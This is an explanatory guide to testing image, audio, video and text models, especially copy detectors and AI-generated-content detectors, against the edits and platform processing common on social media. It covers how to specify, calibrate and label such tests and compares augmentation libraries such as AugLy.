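# Testing image, audio, video and text models with the kinds of edits found on social media

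## What these tests are and why clean test data is not enough

Robustness testing with augmentations checks a machine-learning model against altered versions of its test data. An augmentation is a programmed change to a file or text, such as a crop, a caption, a lower-quality re-encoding or a typing error. The tester takes items with known answers, applies the augmentation, and compares the model's output before and after. The method suits the models that social media companies run on uploads, because an uploaded file has often already passed through several phones, apps and services.

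### One photograph, three models

Suppose someone photographs a flooded street and posts the picture. A second person adds a line of text across the top. A third takes a screenshot of the captioned post, including a user name, some buttons and half a comment. They upload the screenshot to another service, which shrinks it and compresses it again. *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Douze, Tolias and colleagues, 2021) describes such screenshots as a common way of sharing media from phones, and notes that the original often fills only a small region of the new image.

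A classifier, which sorts images into categories such as "natural disaster" or "graphic violence", should give this last copy the same answer as the first, because the buttons don't change the fact that the street is flooded.

A copy detector decides whether an item is an edited copy of one in a reference collection. Given a screenshot of a captioned street photograph, it has to find the original despite the caption and the app interface. It should not match a neighbour's separate photograph of the same street, or an unrelated screenshot that contains the same buttons.

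The third model is an AI-generated-content detector, which detects whether a generative model made or altered the media. The correct answer is "real" for every copy in the series. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explicitly adopts this rule, labelling each image by its original source alone, regardless of what platforms, printers or cameras do to it afterwards.

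These models rely on different evidence, so an edit that doesn't affect one can make another fail. Many copy detectors use a perceptual hash, a short code designed to stay nearly constant when an image changes slightly. The one that *MONET* (2026) describes turns the image grey, shrinks it to 32 × 32 pixels, and keeps one bit for each of 64 coarse light-and-dark patterns. The code leaves out fine detail, so mild recompression and small overlays barely change it, but flips, crops and colour shifts change it more. Screenshots also cause problems because the coarse layout is then largely that of the app. Loosening the match threshold can help, but if it is too loose, unrelated images with similar layouts also match.

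Many detectors of AI-generated content have roughly the opposite weakness. They rely on faint local irregularities that a generator leaves in the pixels, and compression destroys these irregularities. *RA-Det* (2026) found that JPEG compression and blur each reduced the performance of such detectors more than that of a detector built on general-purpose image features.

### Labels, failures and intensity

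An augmentation *t* is label-preserving for an item *x* if *y*(*t*(*x*)) = *y*(*x*), where *y*(*x*) is the correct answer for *x*. A robustness failure occurs when a model *f* answers correctly on the original item but incorrectly on a label-preserving altered copy, so that *f*(*x*) = *y*(*x*) but *f*(*t*(*x*)) ≠ *y*(*x*). The model must be correct on the original because otherwise the count would include items it could not handle even unaltered.

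Whether a change preserves the label depends on the task as well as on the change. Meta AI's *AugLy* (2021), the post that announced the company's augmentation library of the same name, gives the example of the phrase "love the way you smell today" laid over a picture of a skunk. The edited picture is still a copy, so the correct answer for a copy detector stays the same. The overlay may turn the picture into an insult, though, and in that case a model that detects insults should change its output. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that included neural compression among its changes. When a real photograph is compressed this way, a neural network reconstructs its pixels. Calling the result "real" is defensible, but the tester has to decide on that label before the test.

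Intensity measures how strong an augmentation is and is computed from the augmentation's parameters. A result is hard to interpret without it. *FAIR* (2026), which proposes an add-on for AI-generated-content detectors, found that the add-on improved the PatchCraft detector by 18.55% on images at JPEG quality 95. At quality 50, the same combination did worse than PatchCraft alone, so whether it counts as "robust to JPEG" depends on the quality setting.

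Names can mislead in the same way. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) imitates a screenshot by cropping 20% from each side, which leaves 36% of the picture's area, and saving the result at JPEG quality 30. AugLy's version instead adds content around the picture by pasting it into a mock social media page. A detector could easily pass one of these "screenshot" tests and fail the other.

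### Augmentation in training and in testing

In most machine-learning writing, augmentation means transforming training data. *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2025) defines it as a set of transformations *T* applied to the training images, each of which maps an image *x* to a new image *t*(*x*). The aim is to make the examples more varied so that the model generalises better, and the transformations need not resemble anything people do online. In a test, the model's weights stay fixed, and the augmented items are used only to measure its performance.

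The same code can do both jobs, which is convenient but can make test scores misleading. *AugLy* (Papakipos and Bitton, 2022) tested three image classifiers on 250 ImageNet photographs with a range of augmentations, set so that the change was obvious but a person could still recognise the subject. VGG16 and ResNet-152, which had been trained with only a few crops, flips and colour changes, lost accuracy across the range of augmentations. EfficientNet-L2, which had been trained with a much wider range, held up well except under blur and random noise, which its training had not included. Papakipos and Bitton attribute the pattern to the training augmentations. The three models also differ in size and design, so the comparison cannot confirm this, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, a good score under a given change may show only that the model had been trained on that change.

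### Who changes the file, and why

Platform processing is the resizing, recompression and metadata removal that a service automatically applies to every upload. Losing metadata does not affect a model that sees only pixels, but it does affect systems that rely on signed records of a file's origin. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) points out that re-encoding, a screenshot or an upload pipeline strips or invalidates such a record, so the content then circulates without a valid one.

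Ordinary edits are changes users make for their own reasons, such as captions, crops, filters, emoji and reaction screenshots. Meta AI's *The Image Similarity Challenge and data set for detecting image manipulation* (2021) says that most users manipulate images in benign or entertaining ways. These edits can still confuse a model. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) lists cropping and contrast adjustment, along with recompression and resizing, among the steps that can weaken or remove the traces that forensic detectors rely on.

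People also edit content to escape detection. Some of these edits are easy to recognise, especially in text, where Papakipos and Bitton mention inserted punctuation, changed fonts and zero-width characters (characters that take up no space on the screen). Many others look like ordinary edits, such as the cropping, padding, meme-style text and screenshots that Meta AI had seen people use against its systems.

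Unlike ordinary users, evaders keep trying. Douze and colleagues describe a user who uploads something, learns at once whether the platform blocked it, alters it slightly and tries again. Suppose a detector misses 5% of the altered copies in ordinary traffic. An evader who makes twenty attempts, each with an independent 5% chance of success, has about a 64% chance of getting at least one copy through. Real attempts are not independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but average accuracy clearly understates the problem when someone can choose which copy to keep.

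These augmentations differ from perturbations computed from a model's gradients. To compute such a perturbation, an attacker uses the weights of the model, or of a similar one, to find how each pixel should change to push the model toward a wrong output. The resulting change is specific to one image and one model, and is often invisible. An augmentation is a fixed recipe that doesn't depend on the model, and people can usually see its effect. The two need separate tests. Kazempourradi and colleagues describe their routine transformations of watermarked media as a measure of survival in ordinary distribution, which differs from security against a motivated adversary. They cite earlier attacks on Apple's NeuralHash that used imperceptible changes to cause both missed and false matches. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) defines empirical robustness as correct matching under a predefined set of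 modifications, and lists adversarial attacks separately from common transformations in its evaluation.

The vocabulary is inconsistent. Papakipos and Bitton recommend AugLy for generating "adversarial attacks", meaning edits like emoji and screenshots rather than gradient-based attacks. Gushchin and colleagues describe a contest whose 36 changes include a watermark-erasing adversarial attack alongside blur and noise.

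### What lossy compression throws away

Almost every image, sound and video online has gone through lossy compression, which makes a file smaller by discarding detail that people are unlikely to miss. Text is usually compressed without losing anything. The lossy formats differ a lot but share one central step.

A JPEG encoder divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and represents each block as a weighted sum of 64 standard patterns, ranging from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. This loses almost no information. The encoder then divides each weight by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are larger for finer patterns, to which the eye is less sensitive, so many of their weights round to zero. Encoders also commonly store colour at a lower resolution than brightness. Audio formats such as MP3 and AAC do something similar with short stretches of sound, rounding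 most coarsely where a louder sound nearby would mask the error. Video formats such as H.264 first predict parts of a frame from other parts or from neighbouring frames, then transform and round only the difference between the prediction and the actual frame.

The quality setting controls the size of the steps. JPEG quality usually runs from 1 to 100, and a higher number means smaller steps. The number is not a percentage, and 75 in one program may not equal 75 in another. MP3 users normally set a bit rate, and the encoder chooses steps that fit it. H.264 has a "constant rate factor" (CRF), where a higher number means a rougher picture. Kazempourradi and colleagues take JPEG quality 75, MP3 at 128 kilobits per second and H.264 at CRF 23 as common defaults in sharing pipelines. That makes these settings reasonable starting points for a test, though a particular platform may use others.

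A second compression loses more because it rounds values that the first has already changed. For example, if a weight is 37 and the step is 10, the encoder stores 4 and the decoder returns 40, an error of 3. If a platform then re-encodes the file with a step of 7, it divides 40 by 7 and rounds to 6, and the decoder returns 42, an error of 5. Had the platform received the original, it would have stored 5 and the decoder would have returned 35, an error of only 2. Sometimes the second error cancels part of the first, but over thousands of weights the damage tends to accumulate.

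If the second encoder also used a step of 10, 40 would come back as 40 and almost nothing more would be lost. This holds only if the blocks stay aligned and the pixels between them are unchanged. A crop of three pixels shifts the block boundaries, a resize recalculates every pixel, and a caption adds sharp edges that take a lot of data to store. In audio, the small delay that an encoder adds at the start of a file has much the same effect as the crop. A tester who compresses an image twice at the same setting, with no edits in between, will therefore see much less damage than there was to the flooded street image after it moved between two services.

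### How far clean scores can mislead

The largest recorded drops in performance are in detectors of AI-generated content, as expected of models that depend on fine texture. Li and colleagues shared 20,000 images two to six times on services including Telegram, WeChat and Facebook, then tested 17 detectors. One of them, SAFE, recognised 98.29% of the generated images in the original files but only 0.88% after sharing. Its accuracy on real photographs rose from 88.22% to 98.85% because it now labelled nearly every image as real. A test that used only real photographs would therefore have shown an improvement.

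Sharing did not hurt every detector. DIRE, which relies on how a diffusion model reconstructs an image, went from 89.72% to 90.34% on generated images. When Li and colleagues printed, projected or displayed the images and then scanned or photographed the result, DIRE fell to 1.42%. So a detector's robustness to one kind of change is poor evidence that it is robust to another.

Buyers also can't rely on clean scores alone to choose between two detectors. In the contest that Gushchin and colleagues report, half the test images carried one to five randomly chosen changes, applied in sequence. Teams were ranked by ROC AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random generated image a higher score than a random real one, with 0.5 for guessing. The team Shallow Real averaged 0.9953 on unaltered images, the third-best result among the nine teams in the published ranking. On altered images it averaged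 0.8336 and came ninth, just behind PSU, whose clean score was only 0.9227. A drop this large is not inevitable, since the two leading teams did well on both sets of images (about 0.997 clean and 0.972 altered).

Clean test sets can also be flawed. In *GenImage*, a widely used collection of real and generated images, the real images come from JPEG files and the generated ones are saved as PNG, a lossless format. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that this difference made one detector seem to improve when every image went through JPEG compression at quality 50. The real images had already lost detail to compression, so compressing them again at first harmed them less than it harmed the generated ones. Removing this difference between the two classes hardly moved the clean scores but changed the trend under compression, on which robustness claims depend.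 *TextRich* (2026), a newer test set of images that contain text, also stores its generated images as PNG and some of its real ones as JPEG, and the detector that did best on its original files had limited robustness to JPEG compression.

### From the Deepfake Detection Challenge to AugLy

Testing with altered data is older than social media, but three projects at Facebook, now Meta, did much to establish public tests built around the edits seen there. The first was the Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2019–2020, a contest to recognise face-swapped videos. The organisers left the training videos unaltered and augmented about 79% of the test videos (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020, *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*). The second was AugLy, software with more than 100 augmentations for audio, images, text and video, which the company released as open source on 17 June 2021.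 According to Papakipos and Bitton, the organisers of the deepfake contest had used AugLy to evaluate the detectors' robustness, and this influenced which teams finished in the top five. The third was the Image Similarity Challenge, a copy-detection contest that ran from 19 June to 28 October 2021, with query images that AugLy and human editors had altered.

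## Choosing which changes to test and how strong to make them

A test specification lists the augmentations a tester will apply, along with the cause of each, the range of its parameters and the rule for determining the correct answer after the change. It is best to write the specification before scoring any model, because testers can easily find reasons to drop a change once a model they favour has failed on it. Most of the work is finding out how users and platforms alter content. Without that evidence, testers tend to list whatever changes an image library offers, at round-number settings.

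### Evidence about what users do

Platform companies' production logs are the best evidence of which edits people make and how strong those edits are. Douze and colleagues based the mix and strength of their automatic edits roughly on what Facebook saw in production, then shifted it towards difficult changes. But a platform receives the finished file, and usually has to compare it with the original to tell how someone cropped or captioned it. It can do this mainly when its copy detector finds a match, so the statistics largely omit edits that defeat the detector, which are the edits most important to include in a robustness test.

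Moderators' reports fill part of the gap, since someone who has removed the same video ten times can describe what changed between uploads. But moderators mostly see what users complain about or what a model flags, so their reports help with discovering changes but are a poor basis for estimating how common each one is.

Outsiders can search the web for copies of images. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* describes ReWIND, a collection of 9,646 copies of 162 real and generated images, most of them viral. Most of the JPEG files had a quality setting between about 70 and 95. Roughly half the copies were cropped, usually along only one axis, and most of those kept more than 70–80% of the original.

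These figures, including the range of 70 to 95, can go straight into a specification, but they describe distinct files that a search can find, not uploads or views. The researchers found many of the copies through a Google image-matching service, so copies too altered for that service to match are probably under-represented. They also dropped images with a shorter side below 256 pixels and removed byte-identical files. A file that a million people repost unchanged therefore counts once, the same as a file that one person cropped and posted to a forum.

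When no records exist, a tester can ask people to make the edits. Douze and colleagues gave editors a source picture and GIMP, a free image editor, and asked them to edit each picture in about three minutes using two to five tools. People given this task will combine edits in ways a programmer would not think of. But the results are weak evidence of how common each edit is, because the researchers also told the editors to change tools and settings as often as possible.

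### Measuring what platforms do

Platforms rarely disclose how they process uploads, so the usual way to find out is to upload known files, download them and compare the two versions. For *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) did this with 60,000 images on each of Facebook, X and Telegram. The last column of the table below applies the platforms' resizing rules to a typical phone photograph.

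| Platform | Resizing rule | Estimated JPEG quality | A 4,000 × 3,000 photograph becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Width reduced to 720 pixels | 61–92, depending on the image | 720 × 540 |
| X | Width reduced to 1,200 pixels | 87 | 1,200 × 900 |
| Telegram | Height reduced to 800 pixels | 85 | 1,067 × 800 |

Facebook shrinks the photograph to about 3% of its original pixels. If a test of Facebook's effects only recompresses the full-size picture at quality 75, it omits this resizing, which causes most of the damage.

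X made an exception for images of up to 768 × 768 pixels, which it neither resized nor recompressed. Dell'Anna and colleagues sent X 5,000 images from each of eight generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, which produce images of 512 × 512 and 768 × 768 pixels respectively. By this rule, X returned those two generators' 10,000 images unchanged, so a detector's score on them measures its performance on unedited images. A tester who imitates X should check how many test images are within the limit and whether most of those are generated.

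How a file is uploaded to a platform and retrieved from it also affects the result. Dell'Anna and colleagues used the platforms' programming interfaces, but a phone app may shrink a picture before sending it. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026) describes three routes in unusual detail. The researchers retrieved Facebook images through the "Download Your Information" function and Telegram images from a dedicated channel. On WeChat, they pasted pictures into the File Transfer Assistant, avoiding the app's "File" and "Original" modes. If a specification lists only "WeChat", a second tester won't know which of these methods to use.

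All such measurements go out of date because platforms often update their processing, as Dell'Anna and colleagues note, so the numbers in the table need a date beside them. An easier way to spot differences between services is to look at images already posted there. *So-Fake* (2025) did this for real photographs on Reddit, Bluesky, X, Instagram and Tumblr. JPEG was the dominant format on all five, but estimated quality differed noticeably, and image sizes varied more on Reddit and Bluesky than on the other three. Without the originals, though, nobody can tell how much of this comes from the platform and how much from what its users upload.

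Video is harder, partly because platforms limit how much a researcher can upload. In *Bridging the Gap*, Montibeller, Shullani and colleagues (2025) estimate a platform's settings from fewer than 50 uploads per resolution. For each video, they read the frame size and frame rate of the downloaded copy, then re-encode the original at that size in H.264, using constant rate factors from 21 to 50. They keep the lowest factor that gives a bit rate no higher than the download's. For example, if the download runs at 900 kilobits per second, and the re-encoded original runs at 1,005 with a factor of 27 and 895 with 28, the estimate is 28. To imitate the platform on a new video, they average the estimates for the relevant output size.

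This matches the amount of data but not necessarily the picture, because two encoders can use the same number of bits differently. The search also starts at 21, so it would record any gentler compression as 21. As a check, Montibeller and colleagues trained deepfake detectors on unshared videos, then trained them further on either videos that had actually been shared or imitations. Both kinds of extra training gave similar improvements on Facebook videos, but on YouTube videos the imitations helped less for one of the five face-manipulation methods. Because this check used the imitations as training data, it is only indirect evidence that they work as test data.

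Montibeller and colleagues repeated the exercise with uploads made in 2025. BlueSky accepted all 140 validation videos in each class, but limits on Facebook and YouTube allowed only 50. Results were less consistent on those two platforms, and tended to be less consistent for frame sizes whose estimates were based on fewer uploads. A specification should therefore record the number of uploads behind each setting.

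Whatever the medium, a tester can check an imitation of a platform's processing by uploading a hundred of their own files and comparing each download with the imitation's version of the same file. For images, a simple measure of similarity is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE), where MSE is the mean squared difference between pixel values. A higher ratio means a closer match. If the imitation's version is much closer to the original than the download is, the platform is making a change that the specification leaves out.

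### The edits that the EU code names

Companies that offer generative AI in the European Union also have a legal reason to run such tests. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires them to mark their output in a machine-readable way, and the marks must be robust as far as is technically feasible. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, set out how a company can meet this duty. The final version, dated 10 June 2026, does name the edits that marks should survive:

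- for images and video, noise, filtering, recompression, format changes, screenshots, mirroring, cropping, rescaling, rotation, changed aspect ratio, print-and-scan, and filming a screen;
- for audio, voice enhancement, pitch shifting, time stretching, and playing a sound aloud and recording it again;
- for text, word substitution, look-alike characters, inserted or deleted characters, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back.

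Detection should also still work after local changes, such as blurring a face. Signatories must separately assess how well a mark resists deliberate attempts to copy, remove or alter it. The list is open-ended and doesn't include captions, emoji or stickers, though "local changes" could cover them.

The code doesn't specify how strong any of these edits should be. Signatories must test before release and regularly afterwards, under conditions representative of real use, but they use internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Two companies could therefore both report that their marks survive cropping, even if one removed 5% of the picture and the other removed half.

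The code's requirements also apply to all of a company's marks together. Most images, for example, need both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. A screenshot destroys the metadata, but this is acceptable if the watermark survives, so a compliance test has to run the complete detection system. Detectors that look for traces of generation rather than for a mark are optional, because Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider them mature enough to meet the code's quality requirements.

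Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance in other ways, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*. Morais Leitão, a Portuguese law firm, reports that the Commission gave the code a favourable opinion on 8 July 2026 and the AI Board assessed its adequacy the next day. On 18 November 2026, the Commission listed 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The legal duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirms that this period has ended.

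### Three ways to set the strength

**Matching observed frequencies** means drawing each change as often, and as strongly, as it occurs in real traffic. The average score then estimates how the model would do on that traffic. Suppose 60% of copies have only light recompression, and the model gets 95% of these right. It gets 90% right on the 39% of copies with moderate edits, and 30% right on the remaining 1%, which are screenshots. The overall score is 0.60 × 95 + 0.39 × 90 + 0.01 × 30, or 92.4%. If the model failed on every screenshot, the score would fall by only 0.3 points. A frequency-matched score helps predict workload, but it barely reflects how the model handles rare changes, including those an evader would choose.

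It is also easy to get the matching wrong. The researchers who collected ReWIND used its statistics to build AncesTree, a larger set of artificial copies. Each clean image starts a tree five levels deep, with four copies at the first level and two from each copy after that, which makes 124. At every step the program:

- crops with 50% probability, keeping 60–99.9% of the area;
- resizes with 60% probability, to a shorter side of 256–2,048 pixels;
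- compresses with 95% probability, drawing the format and quality from the ReWIND distributions.

The program gives each copy a 50% chance of being cropped at every step because roughly half of the online copies were cropped. But that finding covers each copy's whole history, not a single step. By the fifth level, 97% of copies have been cropped at least once, as have about 92% of copies in the whole tree. Some of these crops are too slight to matter, but the tree still contains many more cropped copies than the web sample did. For half the copies to have a crop after five steps, the probability per step should be about 13%.

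**Raising the strength until people no longer recognise the content** supports a different claim, that the model fails on items people can still identify. The tester shows altered copies to people who haven't seen the originals, increases the strength in steps, and records how many give the right answer at each step. The limit might be the last step at which 90% answer correctly. Douze and colleagues instead asked that the source remain recognisable to the editor, but an editor who has just spent three minutes on a picture will recognise versions of it that new viewers would not.

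This method suits classifiers of visible content, such as the flooded street. It works less well for AI-generated-content detectors because, as Dell'Anna and colleagues point out, people are poor at telling generated media from real media. Viewers can't judge whether a picture retains enough evidence of its origin for any detector to find. They can still set a sensible upper limit for the test by judging whether the picture is clear enough to be worth sharing.

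**Raising the strength until baseline models fall into a chosen range** helps a test separate competitors. Douze and colleagues did this for their copy-detection contest, aiming for baseline scores of 10–40%. If every entrant scored 99%, or close to zero, the ranking would be mostly noise. The resulting scores don't measure failure rates on a platform, because the organisers chose the difficulty to produce them. They also depend on the baselines, since a change that hurts an old model will look hard even if newer designs handle it easily.

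For most purposes, it is best to estimate average performance on a set that matches how often each change occurs in real traffic, and to test each change separately at increasing strengths up to the recognition limit. The separate tests show where a model starts to fail, and testers can reweight the results if some changes become more or less common. Calibrating against baselines is useful mainly for a contest. Scores from differently calibrated sets should not be averaged together, because the result would not serve any of these purposes.

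### Checking that the labels survive

In the skunk example from Papakipos and Bitton, neither the caption nor the photograph would look wrong on its own, so a tester has to review the two together. Forty captions and 5,000 photographs make 200,000 possible combinations, which is too many for anyone to review.

For a model that detects insults, the tester can use captions unrelated to any picture, such as a date or a user name, or have people relabel the finished images. Overlays, crops and blur can hide the evidence that the label depends on. In a deepfake test, for example, a filter may cover the swapped face with a dog mask. Douze and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check their generated set by hand, and that the source content may have disappeared completely from some queries.

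Checking a random sample of altered items gives an upper limit on how common broken labels are. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 items and finds no broken labels. If the true share of broken labels is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/200), so the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1.5% of labels are broken. When the reviewer finds no broken labels, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items checked. If the reviewer finds one among the 200, the limit rises to about 2.4%.

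Whether a 1.5% rate of broken labels is good enough depends on the model's error rate. Broken labels could explain most of an apparent 2% failure rate on altered items, but only a small part of a 30% rate. In the 2% case, the tester needs a larger sample.

The limit applies to the whole mix of changes. If the 200 items cover ten changes equally, each change has only 20 checked items, and finding no errors among them gives an upper bound of about 14% on that change's error rate. Captions could make one label in ten wrong, and a check of 20 items could miss it. It makes sense to check more items for changes that can plausibly alter meaning, and fewer for mild recompression.

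Reviewing the model's failures is also worthwhile, since broken labels are often found among them. But if the tester corrects labels only where the model failed, the score can only go up, because items the model got "right" against a broken label still count as correct. The fair procedure is to review a random sample of successes as well, or to remove every item with the same defect, whatever the model answered.

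For an AI-generated-content detector, the label has to come from records, because a reviewer can't tell where a picture came from by looking at it. Each altered copy should include the identifier of its source file and a list of every operation applied to it. The reviewer then checks that the source matches the records, that none of the operations used a generative model, and that the picture is still visible.

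### A sample specification

The table below is a specification for a detector that classifies whole images as real or generated. "Keep" means that the altered copy has the same label as its source.

| Change | Cause | Parameter range | Label rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook-style processing | Platform processing | Width at most 720 pixels; JPEG quality 61–92 | Keep |
| X-style processing | Platform processing | Width at most 1,200 pixels; JPEG quality 87; no change up to 768 × 768 | Keep |
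| Telegram-style processing | Platform processing | Height at most 800 pixels; JPEG quality 85 | Keep |
| Recompression | Saving and reposting | JPEG quality 95, 85, 75, 65 and 50, run separately | Keep |
| Rescaling | Reposting | Shorter side 256–2,048 pixels; three interpolation methods | Keep |
| Crop | Reposting or reframing | One axis at a time; 60–99.9% of the area left | Keep; exclude if the main subject is gone |
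| Caption | Memes and comments | 50 fixed sentences; text box covering 5–25% of the picture | Keep; draw the text with ordinary font software |
| Mock screenshot | Sharing from a phone | Picture fills 30–80% of the canvas; five interface designs | Keep; no generated pictures in the interface |
| Mirroring and rotation | Selfie apps or evasion | Mirrored; rotated by 2, 5 and 15 degrees | Keep |
| Blurred faces | Privacy | Every detected face, blurred until viewers can't identify the person | Keep; exclude if the blur covers over half the picture |
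| Pasted picture | Collages and stickers | 5–20% of the area | Keep if both pictures have the same label; otherwise exclude |
| AI enhancement or generative fill | Phone and app features | Left out of this test | Needs a separate definition of "generated" |

The platform settings come from Dell'Anna and colleagues, and the rescaling and crop ranges come from AncesTree. The recompression steps cover the range that ReWIND found and extend below it to show where the detector starts to fail. The ranges for captions, screenshots, rotation, blur and pasted pictures are judgments. A tester should mark them as such and replace them with measurements where possible.

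The last row is included because the boundary is already blurred in existing data. Some of the real photographs that Dell'Anna and colleagues used had gone through AI-based enhancement, and they still count as real. That is reasonable for a picture that a phone has sharpened, but it would be strange for one in which an app has generated half the background. If the specification doesn't cover this, the decision is left to whoever assembles the files.

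Alongside the table, the specification must require real and generated images to go through the same changes in the same proportions. Otherwise, the detector may score well by recognising the processing. The specification should also name the compression software and its version, fix the random seed so that a second tester gets the same crops, and give the date of every platform measurement.

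## Choosing a tool: AugLy, other libraries or one's own scripts

Once the specification is written, the tester needs code to make the altered copies. AugLy is the obvious candidate for captions, emoji and mock screenshots, because Meta AI built it around such edits. But Meta has not released a new version for years, and some rows of the sample specification need only a few lines of code. For many tests, it makes sense to use a library for the overlays and a short script for platform processing.

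### How AugLy works

AugLy is a Python package with four sub-libraries, for audio, images, text and video. Each augmentation is available as a function and as a class. The function alters one item immediately. For example, `overlay_emoji(photo, emoji_size=0.15)` returns the photograph with an emoji on it. The class stores the settings, so the tester can apply the same change to thousands of files or combine it with others.

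`Compose` applies a list of changes in order, and `OneOf` picks one from a list at random. Each change has a probability *p* of being applied, which is 1 by default. AugLy's *Image* guide has an example that blurs a picture, changes its colours, and then adds a mock screenshot, an emoji or some text. This could be a good way to make training data, but it makes test results hard to interpret. If a model fails on the pictures with emoji, the blur may be the cause. A tester can measure the effect of one change by running it alone with *p* = 1.

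If the tester passes an empty list for metadata, AugLy adds a record of each change it applies, including its name, the picture's size before and after, and the intensity. The tester still has to add the source file's identifier. The image functions can also update bounding boxes, the rectangles that mark where objects are, so that they still surround those objects after a crop or rotation.

### What the intensity numbers mean

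For crops, resizing and padding, AugLy's reference documentation defines intensity as the percentage of the picture's area that the change removes or adds, relative to the larger of the two versions. If *A*₀ is the area before the change and *A*₁ the area after it, then

intensity = 100 × |*A*₁ − *A*₀| / max(*A*₀, *A*₁).

AugLy's intensity scores can be used to rank crops against each other, but not to judge whether a crop is stronger than a resize. The default crop keeps the middle half of the width and height, which leaves a quarter of the area and gives an intensity of 75. Adding a border until the original fills a quarter of the canvas also has an intensity of 75, although it removes nothing. Shrinking a 4,000 × 3,000 photograph to Facebook's 720 × 540 has an intensity of about 97, yet the whole scene is still visible. A crop of the same intensity would leave only 3% of it.

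Cuts in time work the same way, with duration in place of area. The intensity of an emoji or picture pasted on an image depends on the overlay's opacity and size, so an emoji over a face can have the same intensity as one over empty sky. For captions, the image version uses opacity and font size, whereas the video version uses two corners of a box, according to AugLy's documentation of its video helpers. To compare captions across the two media, testers need their own measure, such as 100 × opacity × the share of the picture covered. By that measure, a half-transparent box over 20% of the frame scores 10 in either medium.

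### A pipeline for picture and sound

Papakipos and Bitton give a short example that alters a video's frames and soundtrack together. The table shows what it would do to a 100-second clip.

| Step | Setting | Effect on the clip |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate | *p* = 0.5 | Tilts the picture in about half of all runs |
| Time crop | Start at 0.2, keep 0.4 | Keeps seconds 20 to 60, so 40 seconds remain |
| Background noise | Default settings | Adds noise to the remaining soundtrack |
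| Tempo | Factor of 2 | Halves the soundtrack to 20 seconds |

The tester combines the two sound steps into an audio pipeline and places it inside a video augmentation called `AugmentAudio`, which alters the soundtrack and recombines it with the frames. The time crop has an intensity of 60. AugLy can also work out which part of the original each part of the result came from. Here, seconds 0–40 of the result came from seconds 20–60 of the original. A test of video copy detection needs this mapping if the model has to locate the copied part as well as find the source.

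The example also shows why the tester should watch a few outputs before making thousands. The new soundtrack is half as long as the picture, so speech no longer matches the speakers' lips. A deepfake detector that compares speech with lip movements might classify a real video as fake because of the tempo change, and the tester could wrongly blame the noise. The order of the steps also matters, because if the sound steps came before the time crop, the crop would keep a different part of the speech.

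AugLy's video functions read a file and write a new one, so each step may compress the video again. A test of rotation would then also measure the effect of re-encoding. To isolate the effect of rotation, the tester can compare the model's score on the rotated video with its score on a control copy that was decoded and re-encoded in the same way but not rotated. Images have the same problem if the tester saves each result as a JPEG. Saving both the altered copies and the controls as PNG avoids it.

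AugLy's video functions overwrite the original file if the tester gives no output path, according to its *Video* guide. It is best to make the folder of originals read-only.

### The comparison of libraries in 2022

Papakipos and Bitton compared AugLy 0.2.1 with three popular libraries for each medium, counting the augmentations each library had at the time.

| Medium | AugLy | Other libraries |
|---|---|---|
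| Audio | 20 | pydub 10, audiomentations 25, torchaudio 58 |
| Image | 34 | torchvision 28, Albumentations 54, imgaug 179 |
| Text | 16 | TextAttack 13, nlpaug 16, textflint 55 |
| Video | 43 | pytorchvideo 19, moviepy 30, vidaug 40 |

The number of augmentations in a library is a poor guide to whether it suits a test of social media edits. imgaug had five times as many image augmentations as AugLy, but Papakipos and Bitton found no text, emoji or screenshot overlays in any of the three other image libraries. imgaug does use the word "overlaying", but the example in its *Blending/Overlaying images* mixes two altered versions of the same picture rather than adding something like a caption. For text, nlpaug and TextAttack mostly replaced whole words, sometimes with antonyms, which can easily reverse the correct answer. Inserting punctuation or changing fonts, as AugLy does, usually leaves the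 correct answer unchanged.

For video, Papakipos and Bitton write that none of the other three libraries could alter the sound or add overlays. But their table of runtimes includes a moviepy time for altering the sound, so the claim is doubtful.

AugLy was usually slower than the fastest alternative, with some exceptions:

| Change | AugLy (seconds) | Another library (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encode an image | 0.041 | Albumentations 0.002 |
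| Blur an image | 0.097 | Albumentations 0.005 |
| Rotate an image | 0.024 | Albumentations 0.028 |
| Shift the pitch of a sound | 1.238 | torchaudio 0.372 |
| Filter out low frequencies | 0.017 | audiomentations 0.413 |
| Add typing errors to a text | 0.276 | textflint 0.0004 |
| Mirror a video | 0.269 | moviepy 0.0001 |

Papakipos and Bitton attribute Albumentations' speed to its use of NumPy arrays, a format for fast numerical work. They kept PIL, Python's standard image library, in AugLy because it makes the code easier to read and to combine with torchvision. For video, they chose the command-line program FFmpeg to save memory. This matters for long files because one minute of uncompressed 1,920 × 1,080 video at 30 frames per second takes up about 11 gigabytes.

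The video times probably don't measure the same work. AugLy writes a finished file, but the moviepy time must exclude most of that work, since no program can decode, mirror and re-encode a video in a ten-thousandth of a second.

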